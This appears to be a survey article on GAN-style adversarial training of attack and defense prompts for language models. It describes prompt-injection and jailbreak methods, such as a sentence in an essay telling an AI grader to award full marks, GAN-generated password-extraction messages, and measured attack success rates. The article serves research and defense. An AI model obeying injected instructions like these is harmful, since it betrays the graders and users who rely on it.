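# GAN-style adversarial training of attack and defense prompts

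## Background: generative adversarial networks and attacks on language models

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial samples, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator receives a mix of real and artificial pictures and estimates the probability that each is real. Training repeatedly adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart and the generator to produce samples that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in 2014 in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

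Researchers have since applied this arrangement to language models. An attacker (an agent, a prompt or a model) produces inputs meant to make a defender misbehave. The defender has to resist them while still doing its ordinary task, and each side improves by competing against the other's latest version.

### The game between generator and discriminator

A single expression describes the whole contest. The discriminator's training makes it as large as possible, the generator's as small as possible:

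min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

In the left-hand term, x is a sample from the real data distribution, p_data. In the right-hand term, z is a list of random numbers drawn from a simple fixed distribution, p_z, and G(z) is the artificial sample that the generator makes from it. D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real. E is the average over many draws, and log is the natural logarithm. Each term has a maximum of zero, which the left-hand term reaches when the discriminator gives every real sample a 1 and the right-hand term reaches when it gives every fake a 0. The generator affects only the right-hand term, and can lower it only by producing samples that the discriminator scores as real. This contest is called a minimax game because the generator minimizes the same quantity that the discriminator maximizes.

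Goodfellow (2017) notes in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that the discriminator is trained as a standard two-class classifier, with the label 1 for everything from the dataset and 0 for everything from the generator.

In the procedure of Goodfellow and colleagues, each training step starts with the discriminator. The program draws m lists of random numbers, has the generator turn them into m fakes, and draws m real samples from the dataset. It averages log D(x) over the real samples and log(1 − D(G(z))) over the fakes, adds the two averages, and moves the discriminator's weights a small distance along the gradient, the direction in which the sum rises fastest. It performs this update k times; the original experiments used k = 1, which requires the least computation. The program then draws m new lists of random numbers and moves the generator's weights a small distance in the direction that lowers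 the average of log(1 − D(G(z))), holding the discriminator's weights fixed. Training the discriminator to completion before each generator update would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, lead to overfitting.

The generator never receives a real sample. All its information about real data arrives through the discriminator's gradient, and Goodfellow remarks that one could just as well regard the discriminator as a teacher. (This channel needs outputs that vary continuously, which text does not.)

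Early in training, the generator learns slowly if it minimizes log(1 − D(G(z))). Its fakes are still crude, so the discriminator identifies them as fake with near certainty, say with D(G(z)) = 0.01. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's raw score, before it is converted into a probability, is then only 0.01 in size, and the generator's weights hardly change. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training the generator to maximize log D(G(z)) instead. Its slope at the same point is 0.99, about a hundred times as steep, and the game's equilibrium stays the same.

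### The best discriminator, and why it ends at one half

Hold the generator fixed and call the distribution of its samples p_gen. The best possible discriminator then has a simple formula. Written as a sum over all possible samples x (strictly, an integral), the value of the game is the total of

p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_gen(x) · log(1 − D(x)).

The discriminator can take a different value at every x, so one can maximize each contribution separately. Write a for p_data(x), b for p_gen(x) and y for D(x). The derivative of a log y + b log(1 − y) is a/y − b/(1 − y). It equals zero when a(1 − y) = by, that is, when y = a/(a + b), and since the function curves downward everywhere, this point is its maximum. Hence

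D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x)).

At a point where the real data have density 0.6 and the generator's samples have density 0.2, the formula gives D = 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. As a check, the point's contribution, 0.6 log D + 0.2 log(1 − D), is about −0.450 at D = 0.75, which is higher than −0.555 at D = 0.5 and −0.524 at D = 0.9. If half of all inputs are real and half are fake, 0.75 is also the probability that a sample at this point is real.

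If the generator improves until p_gen equals p_data everywhere, the formula becomes a/(a + a), which is 1/2 at every point, whatever the value of a. This is the discriminator's best possible answer, because real and artificial samples are now equally common at every point and no feature of a sample carries information about its origin. The value of the game is then log ½ + log ½ = −log 4, or about −1.386. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that against the best discriminator every other generator does worse, by twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The matching generator and the discriminator that always outputs 1/2 therefore form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

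The proof applies to an ideal game in which the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and training adjusts the distribution p_gen directly. Real training instead adjusts a network's weights, and the 2014 paper states that its proofs do not apply there. This limitation remains. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates the result for the ideal game and adds that the classical conditions for convergence fail with neural networks.

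### Prompts, jailbreaks and injections

A language model continues the text it receives, which is called the prompt. In a commercial product, the prompt usually has more than one author. The developer writes a system prompt with standing instructions on matters such as the task, the tone and what to keep confidential, and the user adds a request. If the model works as an agent, web pages, emails and files also enter the prompt as it works. Labels mark the source of each piece, and developers train their models to rank the pieces by source, an approach known as the instruction hierarchy. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's account of an attacking model that it trained, describes a ranking in which instructions from the system and the developer take precedence over the user's, and a tool's output should not override any of them.

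A jailbreak is a user prompt that gets a model to give help its rules forbid, for example through rewording, a fictional frame or role-play. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorize. The injection is direct when the user types it to override the developer, and indirect when it is in content that the model reads for someone, such as a web page or a calendar entry. The victim of an indirect injection is often the user, who may never see the text.

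People confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, and Willison (2024), the programmer who coined "prompt injection", objected to this. His test, reproduced on the web page *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is whether an application combines a developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text. If it doesn't, an attack may be a jailbreak but is not an injection. The two can overlap, since a user may override a system prompt to obtain forbidden help. The distinction matters because it affects how to check whether an attack worked. Someone has to assess how harmful the answer is after a jailbreak, whereas after an injection it is often enough to check whether a specific event occurred, such as the disclosure of a PIN.

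Suppose a school has a language model grade essays against a rubric, and a student adds a sentence to an essay telling the model to disregard the rubric and award full marks. This is an indirect injection because the school is the user and the essay is only material for the model to read. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tried this on 100 ninth-grade essays from an Estonian trial exam, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the grader. A single added sentence raised the mark by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, with gains ranging from 2 to 16 points. They do not present this as a systematic analysis, and their grading prompt contained no protection against injection.

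### Judging an attack, and the price of defending

An attack-defense loop, meaning any procedure that improves an attacker and a defender against each other, needs a judge to decide whether each attack succeeded. The judge is a program or a model, and its verdicts set both sides' scores. In Wallace and colleagues' experiments, programs check the direct injections, while for jailbreaks a rubric measures how close the answer comes to a maximally harmful one. A GAN has no separate judge because the discriminator's own output is the score.

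The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that achieve their goal, as scored by the judge. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, a larger study of automatic graders, define it as

ASR = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(a′) > f(a)],

where N is the number of attempts, f(a) the score of a student's original answer, f(a′) the score of the same answer with the injection added, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They collected 100 answers to each of 30 questions and tested five language models as graders against three kinds of attack: templates written by hand, prompts that another language model revised over several rounds, and batches of 32 invented grading examples that all award full marks. The average ASR was 56.9%. The invented examples worked best. The automatic revisions did less well, which Li and colleagues put down to poor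 feedback, since a bare score does not reveal why an attempt failed.

An ASR is hard to interpret without its definition. In this study any rise in the score, however small, counts as a success, so a grader whose marks vary between runs would record some successes even without an attack. The number of tries also matters. Li and colleagues count single attempts, whereas one measurement in *GPT-Red* counts a scenario as broken if at least one of several attacks succeeds. An attack that works one time in ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries.

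A defender that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless. Evaluations therefore also need to measure over-refusal, which is refusing or flagging harmless requests, and performance on the ordinary task. Li and colleagues found that placing warnings in the grader's prompt changed the marks of ordinary answers by less than 1%, but the warnings gave weak protection, and the ASR stayed above 30% for most of the graders.

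Automatic grading is also the test task of *AEGIS* (2025), a framework that improves attack prompts and defense prompts against each other.

### How reinforcement learning changes a model

Loops that train models, rather than only rewriting prompts, usually use reinforcement learning. The model produces several responses to the same prompt, and the judge gives each a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For example, if a defender answers an attack eight times and resists it twice, with a reward of 1 for resisting and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.25. A common variant scales each response's effect on training by its reward minus that average, which gives +0.75 for each of the two good responses and −0.25 for each of the six bad ones. This method needs a judge that can recognize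 a good response, but not the written model answers that supervised training would require. Many implementations also subtract a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Without this penalty, the model can drift into odd text that happens to score well and lose its other abilities.

If all eight responses earn the same reward, every distance from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. A GAN generator has the same problem when the discriminator rejects its fakes with certainty, so both kinds of training need an opponent that wins only some of the time.

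### Why a list of known attacks is not enough

Wallace and colleagues argue that the obvious way to harden a model, training it to resist a collection of attacks that have worked, leaves it vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. They say such collections are small, so models quickly overfit to the patterns in them.

The grading study shows that a defense can resist one kind of attack and fail against another. It tested guard models, which are separate programs that screen each submission before the grader sees it. The guards were scored by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and has a maximum of 1. A guard called OSS-Guard scored 0.970 against the handwritten templates, which resemble widely known attacks, but only 0.114 against the automatically revised prompts and 0.060 against the invented grading examples, of which it caught about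 3 in 100. Another guard, PIGuard, declined far less, from 0.963 to 0.932 and 0.860 respectively. The comparison is only indirect evidence about training sets, because Li and colleagues used existing guards and did not train either one.

A defender trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed list of attacks stops learning once it resists all of them, because all its responses then earn the same reward. This happens even if the list is large and varied, and attacks that aren't on it may still work. A GAN avoids this problem because its generator keeps producing new fakes in response to the current discriminator. Similarly, an attacker that learns can keep producing new attacks in response to the current defender.

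Wallace and colleagues trained some defenders against fixed language models that wrote attacks on request, and others against an attacker that was learning at the same time, which is known as self-play. On direct prompt injections held out from training, the self-play defenders improved fastest and ended up the most robust. OpenAI ran this comparison on its own models and mostly with its own tests.

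## Moving the adversarial game from images to text

The discriminator's gradient can guide an image generator but not a text generator, so researchers who bring the adversarial game to language have to guide the generator another way.

### Why a word cannot be nudged

Let θ be one of the generator's weights and x one of its samples. By the chain rule, the effect of the weight on the discriminator's estimate D is

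∂D/∂θ = (∂D/∂x) · (∂x/∂θ),

the effect of the sample on D multiplied by the effect of the weight on the sample. Take a pixel with a brightness of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. If D rises by 0.8 per unit of brightness, and brightness rises by 0.5 per unit of weight, the product is 0.4. Raising the weight by 0.01 then raises D by about 0.004. The pixel moves to 0.525, which is as valid a brightness as 0.52.

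A language model instead picks from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. One exact way to draw is to add a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and take the token with the highest total. Suppose the totals are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.5 for "car". The model writes "cat", and it still writes "cat" if a small change in a weight raises the total for "dog" to 1.01. The sample has not changed, so ∂x/∂θ is zero, and the product is zero however large the other factor is. The output changes only when another token's total overtakes the highest, and then it jumps to that token. *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution* (Kusner and Hernández-Lobato, 2016) therefore describes the gradients that flow back through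 discrete data as always zero.

Shifting the numbers that represent a word does not help either. Networks represent each token as a list of numbers, and the discriminator's gradient gives a direction in which to shift the list for "cat". But as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *SeqGAN*, a limited dictionary probably has no token that corresponds to so small a change. Another difficulty, they add, is that the discriminator can score only a finished text, while the generator has to choose its words one at a time.

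### Generation as reinforcement learning

Although the chosen word jumps, its probability varies smoothly with the weights, and reinforcement learning needs nothing more. Write p(x) for the probability that the generator produces text x, and R(x) for the reward, here the discriminator's estimate that x is real. The average reward is the sum of p(x)R(x) over all texts. Its gradient is the sum of R(x)∇p(x), and since ∇p(x) = p(x)∇log p(x),

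∇E[R(x)] = E[R(x) · ∇log p(x)].

The program can estimate the right-hand side by generating some texts, scoring them with the discriminator and making each text more likely in proportion to its score. This estimator, called REINFORCE, uses only the discriminator's scores, so the program never differentiates the discriminator.

Yu and colleagues built SeqGAN on reinforcement learning. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the reward comes when the text is complete. To value a word in the middle of a sentence, the program has the generator finish the sentence several times and averages the discriminator's scores. If three completions score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the word's value is 0.3. Training starts with maximum likelihood, the usual method for language models, which adjusts the generator's weights to make the actual next token in real text as probable as possible. The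 discriminator is trained next, and then the two alternate.

In one experiment, 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged whether a person or a machine had written each of 60 poems. They judged 54% of SeqGAN's poems to be human-written, compared with 42% of those from a model trained only with maximum likelihood and 60% of the real poems. There were only 20 poems from each source. Yu and colleagues also found that when the generator took many steps for each discriminator update, the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading.

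Rewards give a noisier training signal than gradients. An image discriminator's gradient indicates how to change each pixel, whereas a reward is a single number that doesn't identify which word was at fault. Weight-level loops, which train the attacker, the defender or both, mostly use rewards despite this noise.

### Softened words and search in words

The other early solution keeps the gradient and gives up the word. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato replace the choice of the highest total with a blend of all tokens:

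y = softmax((h + g)/τ),

where h is the list of scores, g the random numbers and τ a positive setting. The softmax function raises e to the power of each entry and divides the results by their sum, which yields positive shares that add up to 1. With the totals from the example above and τ = 1, the blend is 63% "cat", 23% "dog" and 14% "car". Lifting the total for "dog" to 1.01 now raises its share from 0.231 to 0.233, so the gradient is no longer zero. At τ = 5 the blend is nearly even (39%, 32% and 29%), and at τ = 0.25 it is 98% "cat". Training starts with a high τ and lowers it.

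Kusner and Hernández-Lobato tried this on 5,000 strings of at most 12 characters, such as x + x − x/x. Some of the generated strings are close to the training data, but many of the samples printed in the paper break the simple grammar. They present the result as a proof of concept.

A blend also differs visibly from real text. *Learning to Repair Software Vulnerabilities with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) notes that a real token always has one share equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, while a softened token almost never does. A discriminator could therefore recognize fakes without learning anything about language. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato narrow the gap by softening the real characters too, giving the correct one a probability of about 0.9. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) describes the statistical trade-off between REINFORCE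 and softening. REINFORCE gives estimates that are correct on average but vary widely, while softening gives estimates that vary less but are systematically off.

Large language models made another approach practical, in which a model proposes several rewordings and a program tests them and keeps the best one. *SecPO* (2026) uses this approach to train a model against prompt injection. For each example in a batch, an attacker model proposes n candidate injections, the model in training responds to all of them, and a judge model scores how far each response follows the injection. The program keeps the best candidate and repeats the search for T rounds, so each example takes n × T attempts. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 processors. The attacker's weights stay fixed, and only its injections improve, through testing against the latest version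 of the defender.

*Prompt Optimization via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (Do, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses the same propose-and-select step to revise both players' prompts, a method called adv-ICL. *AEGIS* adds written criticism of a prompt, called a textual gradient because it guides the edit as a gradient guides a change in weights.

### What the language GANs achieved

Early work on text GANs aimed to improve generated text, not to attack models. A model trained by maximum likelihood predicts each word from real text during training but from its own output during generation, so an early mistake can produce contexts that never appeared in training. Researchers called this problem exposure bias and hoped that GANs would fix it, because a GAN's generator also works from its own output during training.

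Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, showed that the apparent gains came largely from poor measurement. Many papers had scored only the quality of the samples. A common measure, BLEU, counts how many short word sequences in the generated text also occur in a reference collection, and a model that repeats one good sentence forever gets a perfect score. (The attack success rate has the same gap, because an attacker that always sends the same working attack scores 100%.)

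As a remedy, they varied the temperature, which divides the token scores before the softmax, as τ does above. A low temperature gives better but more repetitive text. On a synthetic test of quality in which lower is better, the published GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74. An ordinary maximum-likelihood model beat them all at lower temperatures. It scored 9.40 at its normal temperature of 1, where the GANs seem better, but 5.50 at 0.4 and 4.58 at 0.001, although at 0.001 it produced a single sequence over and over.

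A fair comparison therefore has to measure quality and diversity together, over a range of temperatures. Compared this way, the maximum-likelihood models did better than the GANs at every level of diversity, on both synthetic data and news text, even though Caccia and colleagues had given their own GAN 300 trials to find good settings and the maximum-likelihood model only a sixth as many. The best GANs were those that had changed least from their maximum-likelihood starting point. Output diversity dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Caccia and colleagues also found most of the official GAN programs prone to mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of output.

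A year later, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained a language GAN without any maximum-likelihood stage. Early in training, a discriminator that judges whole sentences rejects everything the generator writes, and the generator learns nothing, so theirs scored the text after every token. With this change, large batches, and limits on the discriminator, the GAN roughly matched maximum-likelihood training on several measures of quality and diversity. Its perplexity was still much worse, at 154 against 42. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among when it predicts real text, so lower is better.

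These networks were small by current standards, and the results do not show what adversarial training does to a modern model. But the argument in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (2022) does not depend on model size. GANs are attractive when a model's probabilities are hard to compute. A language model can easily compute the probability of any text, so it can be trained with maximum likelihood, which is simpler.

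*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) revives this design to train a student model to imitate a teacher model from the teacher's text alone. The discriminator learns to score the teacher's responses above the student's, and its score for the student's response is the student's reward, much as in SeqGAN. Here too, both networks need a warm-up on the teacher's responses before adversarial training starts.

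### A GAN trained on attack messages

In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Attacks with LSTM-Based Generative Adversarial Networks*, Rashid, Bollis and colleagues (2025) applied the language GAN to prompt attacks almost unchanged. LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) are an older kind of neural network that reads text one token at a time and needs far less computing power than a large language model. The researchers were concerned that people with modest hardware could use LSTMs to produce attacks in bulk.

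The real data came from Mosscap, a game by the security company Lakera in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. After removing near-duplicates and messages of unsuitable length, Rashid and colleagues had 52,316 messages for training and 15,732 for testing. They trained SeqGAN and RelGAN first by maximum likelihood and then adversarially. RelGAN, a 2019 design, uses continuous approximations of discrete word choices. For comparison, they adapted a one-billion-parameter Llama model to the same messages.

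They sent 200 messages from each source to GPT-4o, which had instructions to protect a password. The players' original messages succeeded just over 20% of the time, Llama's 18%, RelGAN's 9% and SeqGAN's under 5%. A message counted as successful if it revealed any information about the password, even a clue or some of its letters, so the rates for obtaining the whole password may be lower.

Rashid and colleagues also tested the attacks on Gandalf, a similar game whose levels add progressively stronger defenses. From the third level on, success rates for all sources stayed around 10%. RelGAN did best at the fourth level, and they suggest that such attacks may exploit weaknesses in defenses that rely on a language model. But they tried only 50 messages per source, so 10% is five messages, and RelGAN's lead at a single level is weak evidence.

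PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta that labels messages as attacks or harmless, flagged over 99% of the messages from both GANs and 93.75% of those from Llama. Rashid and colleagues did not test it on harmless messages, so its false alarm rate in this setting is unknown.

The main weakness of the GANs' messages was poor language. When GPT-4o graded samples for grammar, spelling and clarity, SeqGAN's scored worst on all three. Rashid and colleagues propose that defenses check incoming messages for poor language. This would do little against Llama, whose messages had better grammar and spelling than the human originals, and it would also block harmless users who write badly. The researchers also conclude that poor language did not reduce the GANs' success against the language-model defenses. Their GPT-4o figures suggest otherwise, since the two GANs had both the worst language and the lowest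 success, but four sources of messages are too few to establish a cause.

The design limited what these GANs could achieve. The discriminator learned to tell players' messages from generated ones, and training rewarded the generator for messages that resembled the players', whether or not those messages worked. PromptGuard already recognized over 99% of the original messages, so good imitations were bound to be caught too. Training also included no defender, so these GANs did not form an attack-defense loop.

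### Where the correspondence holds

An attack-defense loop looks like a GAN if we treat the attacker as the generator and the defender as the discriminator. The table compares the parts in six systems.

| System | In the generator's place | In the discriminator's place | Real data to match | Source of the loss or reward | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN for images | Network that makes pictures | Network that labels pictures real or artificial | Real pictures | Discriminator's estimate | Generator |
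| Rashid and colleagues | Network that writes attack messages | Network that separates players' messages from generated ones | Players' messages | Discriminator | Generator |
| Distillation | Student model | Network that separates teacher from student | Teacher's responses | Discriminator's score | Student |
| Do and colleagues | Prompt for doing a task | Prompt for labeling outputs real or generated | Correct outputs | Discriminator's probabilities | Generator's prompt |
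| *AEGIS* | Attack prompts | Defense prompt that detects attacks | None | Results of attack and detection, with written feedback | Defense prompt |
| *SecPO* | Injections found by search | Model that must resist them | None | Judge model's score | Defending model |

The column for real data marks the deepest difference. A GAN generator has a distribution to reproduce, and its reward disappears once it has done so. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves this form of the reward for the distillation game. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, the best discriminator's reward for a response is

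log(teacher's probability / student's probability).

Suppose the teacher gives two answers equally often, while the student gives the first answer 90% of the time. The reward is log(0.5/0.9), about −0.59, for the first answer and log(0.5/0.1), about 1.61, for the second, so training makes the student give the second answer more often. When the student gives both equally often, both rewards are zero and training no longer favors either answer.

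Suppose an attacker has two attacks that work 30% and 20% of the time against the current defender. Using them equally often gives an average success rate of 25%, while using only the better one gives 30%. An attacker rewarded only for success therefore drops the weaker attack. The reward alone does not bring that attack back, but a defender that learns to resist the stronger one can. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model slows this loss of variety, but the attacker's goal is not to match that model.

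GANs and security loops also differ in which player is wanted after training. A GAN's user normally keeps the generator and discards the discriminator, which in the ideal game ends up assigning every input a 1/2 probability of being real. One exception is semi-supervised learning, which Goodfellow describes as a use of GANs where the aim is a good classifier trained from few labeled examples. A security loop is run to improve the defender. If that defender is a detector, the ideal GAN outcome would make it useless, because it would give every message a 50% chance of being an attack.

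Finally, a GAN's discriminator judges whether a sample is real or generated, but a defender should mostly ignore where a text came from. The same attack is equally dangerous whether a person or a machine wrote it, and a harmless message from a machine should pass. Detectors such as the one in AEGIS instead separate malicious from harmless text. The discriminator in *CAVGAN* (2025) does too, but it works on a language model's internal representations rather than on words. SecPO's defender has to do more than classify text. If it is asked to summarize a web page that contains an injected instruction, it should still summarize the page without following that instruction.

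Strictly, a GAN needs real data, a discriminator that separates real data from generated data, and a generator trained to make the two indistinguishable. SeqGAN, the distillation game, adv-ICL and the networks of Rashid and colleagues all meet this definition. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) also keeps the original GAN formula, and argues that large language models had previously lacked a "general and complete" game of this kind. AEGIS, SecPO and the self-play that Wallace and colleagues used at OpenAI share only the two-player form with GANs. The proof that an ideal GAN ends with the generator matching the data does not apply to these three methods, because they have no data distribution for the attacker to match.

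## Loops that rewrite prompts and leave the model unchanged

The attack-defense loops that take the least compute change only the text a model reads before it answers. Most of them don't need access to the model's weights, so researchers can run them on commercial models over the internet. These loops often use written criticism to decide how to change a prompt.

### Written criticism in place of a gradient

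*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced textual gradients with a program called ProTeGi. The user supplies a rough prompt and a set of examples with known answers. The program runs the prompt on 64 examples and shows the mistakes, four at a time, to a language model, which is asked to explain why the prompt failed. These explanations are the textual gradients. The model then rewrites the prompt to fix each flaw and paraphrases the rewritten prompts to produce more candidates.

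One of the test tasks was detecting jailbreaks. The starting prompt was for detecting a user's attempt to break through an AI system's protections. It failed on a message in which a user asked about the methods of child abusers, supposedly for a school project. Human annotators had labeled the message a jailbreak. The model criticized the prompt for focusing too narrowly on jailbreaks and rewrote it to detect messages related to child grooming. The new prompt might catch this message, but it would miss most other jailbreaks.

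A rewrite based on criticism isn't guaranteed to lower the loss on the examples at hand, as a small enough step with a true gradient is, so ProTeGi has to test its candidates. It runs more tests on prompts that have scored well or that it has hardly tried, and keeps the best four for the next step. On jailbreak detection, this search reached an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.80 for a single large batch of candidates with the same testing budget. Scores on the test messages peaked after about three steps.

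Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested how far the comparison with gradients holds. If criticism worked like a gradient, training on wrong answers should lower accuracy. They replaced the correct training answers with wrong ones on three sets of science, logic and arithmetic questions and found no significant drop. Training for 100 steps on only 30 questions did not cause overfitting either. They attribute this to criticism mostly producing general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep answers short, and rarely drawing on any particular question. They used a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their tests could have missed small effects.

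Melcer and colleagues also tried a GAN-like version in which a critic's prompt and the answering prompt improve together. One of its best prompts told the model never to answer "unknown" in puzzles about who is lying, falsely claiming that every puzzle has a definite answer. The critic had given a wrong solution to a puzzle with no definite answer, and the rewriting step turned the mistake into a rule. The rule still raised accuracy because the model had been answering "unknown" far too often. A prompt for detecting attacks could similarly score higher by flagging anything doubtful on a test where most messages are attacks.

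On the same puzzles, choosing the best of five rewrites at each step worked better than adopting every rewrite untested. Testing a single rewrite and rejecting it if it did worse gave no significant improvement. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from making many attempts, regardless of what the criticism suggests.

### A GAN made of prompts

In adv-ICL, Do and colleagues keep the GAN objective but replace the two sets of weights with two prompts, U for the generator and V for the discriminator. Each prompt consists of an instruction and a few worked examples. For an input x with the correct output y, the game is

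min over U, max over V: J = E[log D_V(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D_V(x, G_U(x)))],

where G_U(x) is the generator's output and D_V is the probability that the discriminator chooses the option "real" over "generated". The discriminator sees the input together with the output, so it can object to a fluent summary of the wrong article.

Each round starts with the discriminator. The program draws five training examples, calculates J and has a language model write five variants of the discriminator's instruction. It recalculates J for each variant and adopts the one with the highest J if it beats the current instruction. It then revises the worked examples one by one in the same way. Next, it revises the generator's prompt, this time adopting variants that lower J. Suppose the discriminator gives a real output 0.8 and a generated one 0.4, so that J = log 0.8 + log 0.6, or about −0.73. A new discriminator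 instruction that reduces 0.4 to 0.3 raises J to −0.58. If a new generator instruction then produces an output that scores 0.6, J falls to −1.14.

The method aims to improve a model's answers rather than its security, and it involves no attempt to make the model misbehave. Do and colleagues tested it on 13 tasks, including summarization, translation and arithmetic, with at most 20 labeled examples for training. With ChatGPT as the generator, accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 79.4% to 82.3%, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, rose from 71.0% to 74.0%. Without the discriminator, repeated rewriting lowered the math score to 71.6%. Simpler ways of choosing among prompt variants did not help much either. For example, choosing by word overlap with reference answers gave 78.7%. These comparisons suggest that the discriminator's score is useful for selecting prompts.

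Three rounds of training worked best. After two more rounds, ChatGPT's score on the 80 math validation problems fell from 82.5% to 77.5%, a difference of only four correct answers.

Do and colleagues also advise matching the generator and discriminator in ability, because they found that a stronger discriminator can harm the result. The evidence for this is thin. Their worst math score, 20.6%, came from a small generator paired with a much stronger discriminator, but they do not report that generator's score without adv-ICL. A larger generator, Vicuna 13B, scored 43.9% with an equal discriminator and 44.2% with a stronger one.

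They prove that the game converges to the GAN's equilibrium if the rewriting model can produce every possible prompt and each player has some prompt that makes it perform optimally. The main doubt about prompt-level loops is whether any prompt is good enough, and the second condition assumes that one is. They add that convergence in practice needs empirical study.

### An attacker and a detector for graded essays

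*AEGIS* applies both the two-player contest and written criticism to security. In its setup, GPT-4.1-mini grades student essays. The attacker is a set of prompts designed to raise an essay's grade when inserted into it. The defender is a prompt that has the model check whether an essay contains an attempt to influence the grading.

The two sides take turns over eight rounds:

1. The program looks for attacks that the detector caught or that barely raised the grade. A language model explains these failures and rewrites the attacks.
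2. The program tests the new attacks against the best current detection prompt and keeps a pool of the k highest-scoring ones. It repeats this cycle of criticism, rewriting and testing up to eight times.
3. It picks the attack from the pool that scores best on separate validation essays, and freezes it.
4. The defender goes through the same steps. The criticism now concerns missed attacks and false alarms, the program tests new detection prompts against the frozen attack, and the best prompt becomes the attacker's next target.

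At the start of each turn, the program rescores the player's old pool of prompts against the new opponent, so a few of them can survive. But the defender trains against only one attack at a time, so the loop can cycle back to attacks that an earlier defense had stopped.

Two quantities make up the attack score. One is the attack success rate, which in *AEGIS* means only the share of attempts that escape detection. The other is the gain in the grade relative to the largest possible gain:

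Δ = (attacked grade − original grade) / (maximum grade − original grade),

with Δ = 0 if the original grade is already the maximum. The full score is

attack score = w₁ · ASR^p₁ + w₂ · Δ^p₂.

The weights w set the importance of each part, and a power p above 1 makes improvements near the top of the range count for more. The experiments use weights of 0.5 and powers of 1. If an attack raises a grade from 4 to 8 out of 10 and escapes detection 90% of the time, then Δ = 4/6 ≈ 0.667 and the score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.667 ≈ 0.783. Raising a grade from 6 to 10 with the same detection rate would give Δ = 1 and a score of 0.95.

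Because the two parts are added, a sentence that always escapes detection but never changes the grade scores 0.5, and so does one that always wins full marks but is always detected. Neither would help a cheating student. Multiplying the parts would give both sentences a score of zero.

The defense score is also a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.5 each on the detection rate (the share of injected essays that the detector flags) and the clearance rate (the share of harmless essays that it lets through). A detector that flags every essay or none scores 0.5.

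*AEGIS* extends the method of Pryzant and colleagues in two ways. First, it separates criticism by goal. An attack prompt gets separate advice on escaping detection and on raising the grade, and a detection prompt gets separate advice on catching attacks and on clearing harmless essays. Second, the program stores past criticism in a buffer and shows it to the model with each new request, so that the model looks for new flaws.

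The detection prompts grew longer and more specific. In one run, the starting prompt asked whether the essay strayed from its topic, and it caught 4% of the students' injections. The fourth-round prompt listed subtle, conditional and positively worded attempts to steer the grade, told the model to report an injection whenever it was unsure, and caught 77%. The eighth-round prompt also covered indirect appeals and instructions anywhere in the text, and caught 85%.

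### What eight rounds achieved

The researchers used 50 harmless essays written by a GPT model, 40 to train the prompts and 10 for validation. For the final test they used real essays from a course at National Taiwan University, 143 with injections and 100 without. The table shows averages over three runs. The attacker's figures come from tests against a fixed detection prompt written by hand.

| Round | Detection rate | Clearance rate | Attacks that escape the handwritten prompt | Share of the possible grade gain (Δ) |
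|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(Elsewhere *AEGIS* gives the final clearance rate as 0.89 and the number of injected essays as 147.)

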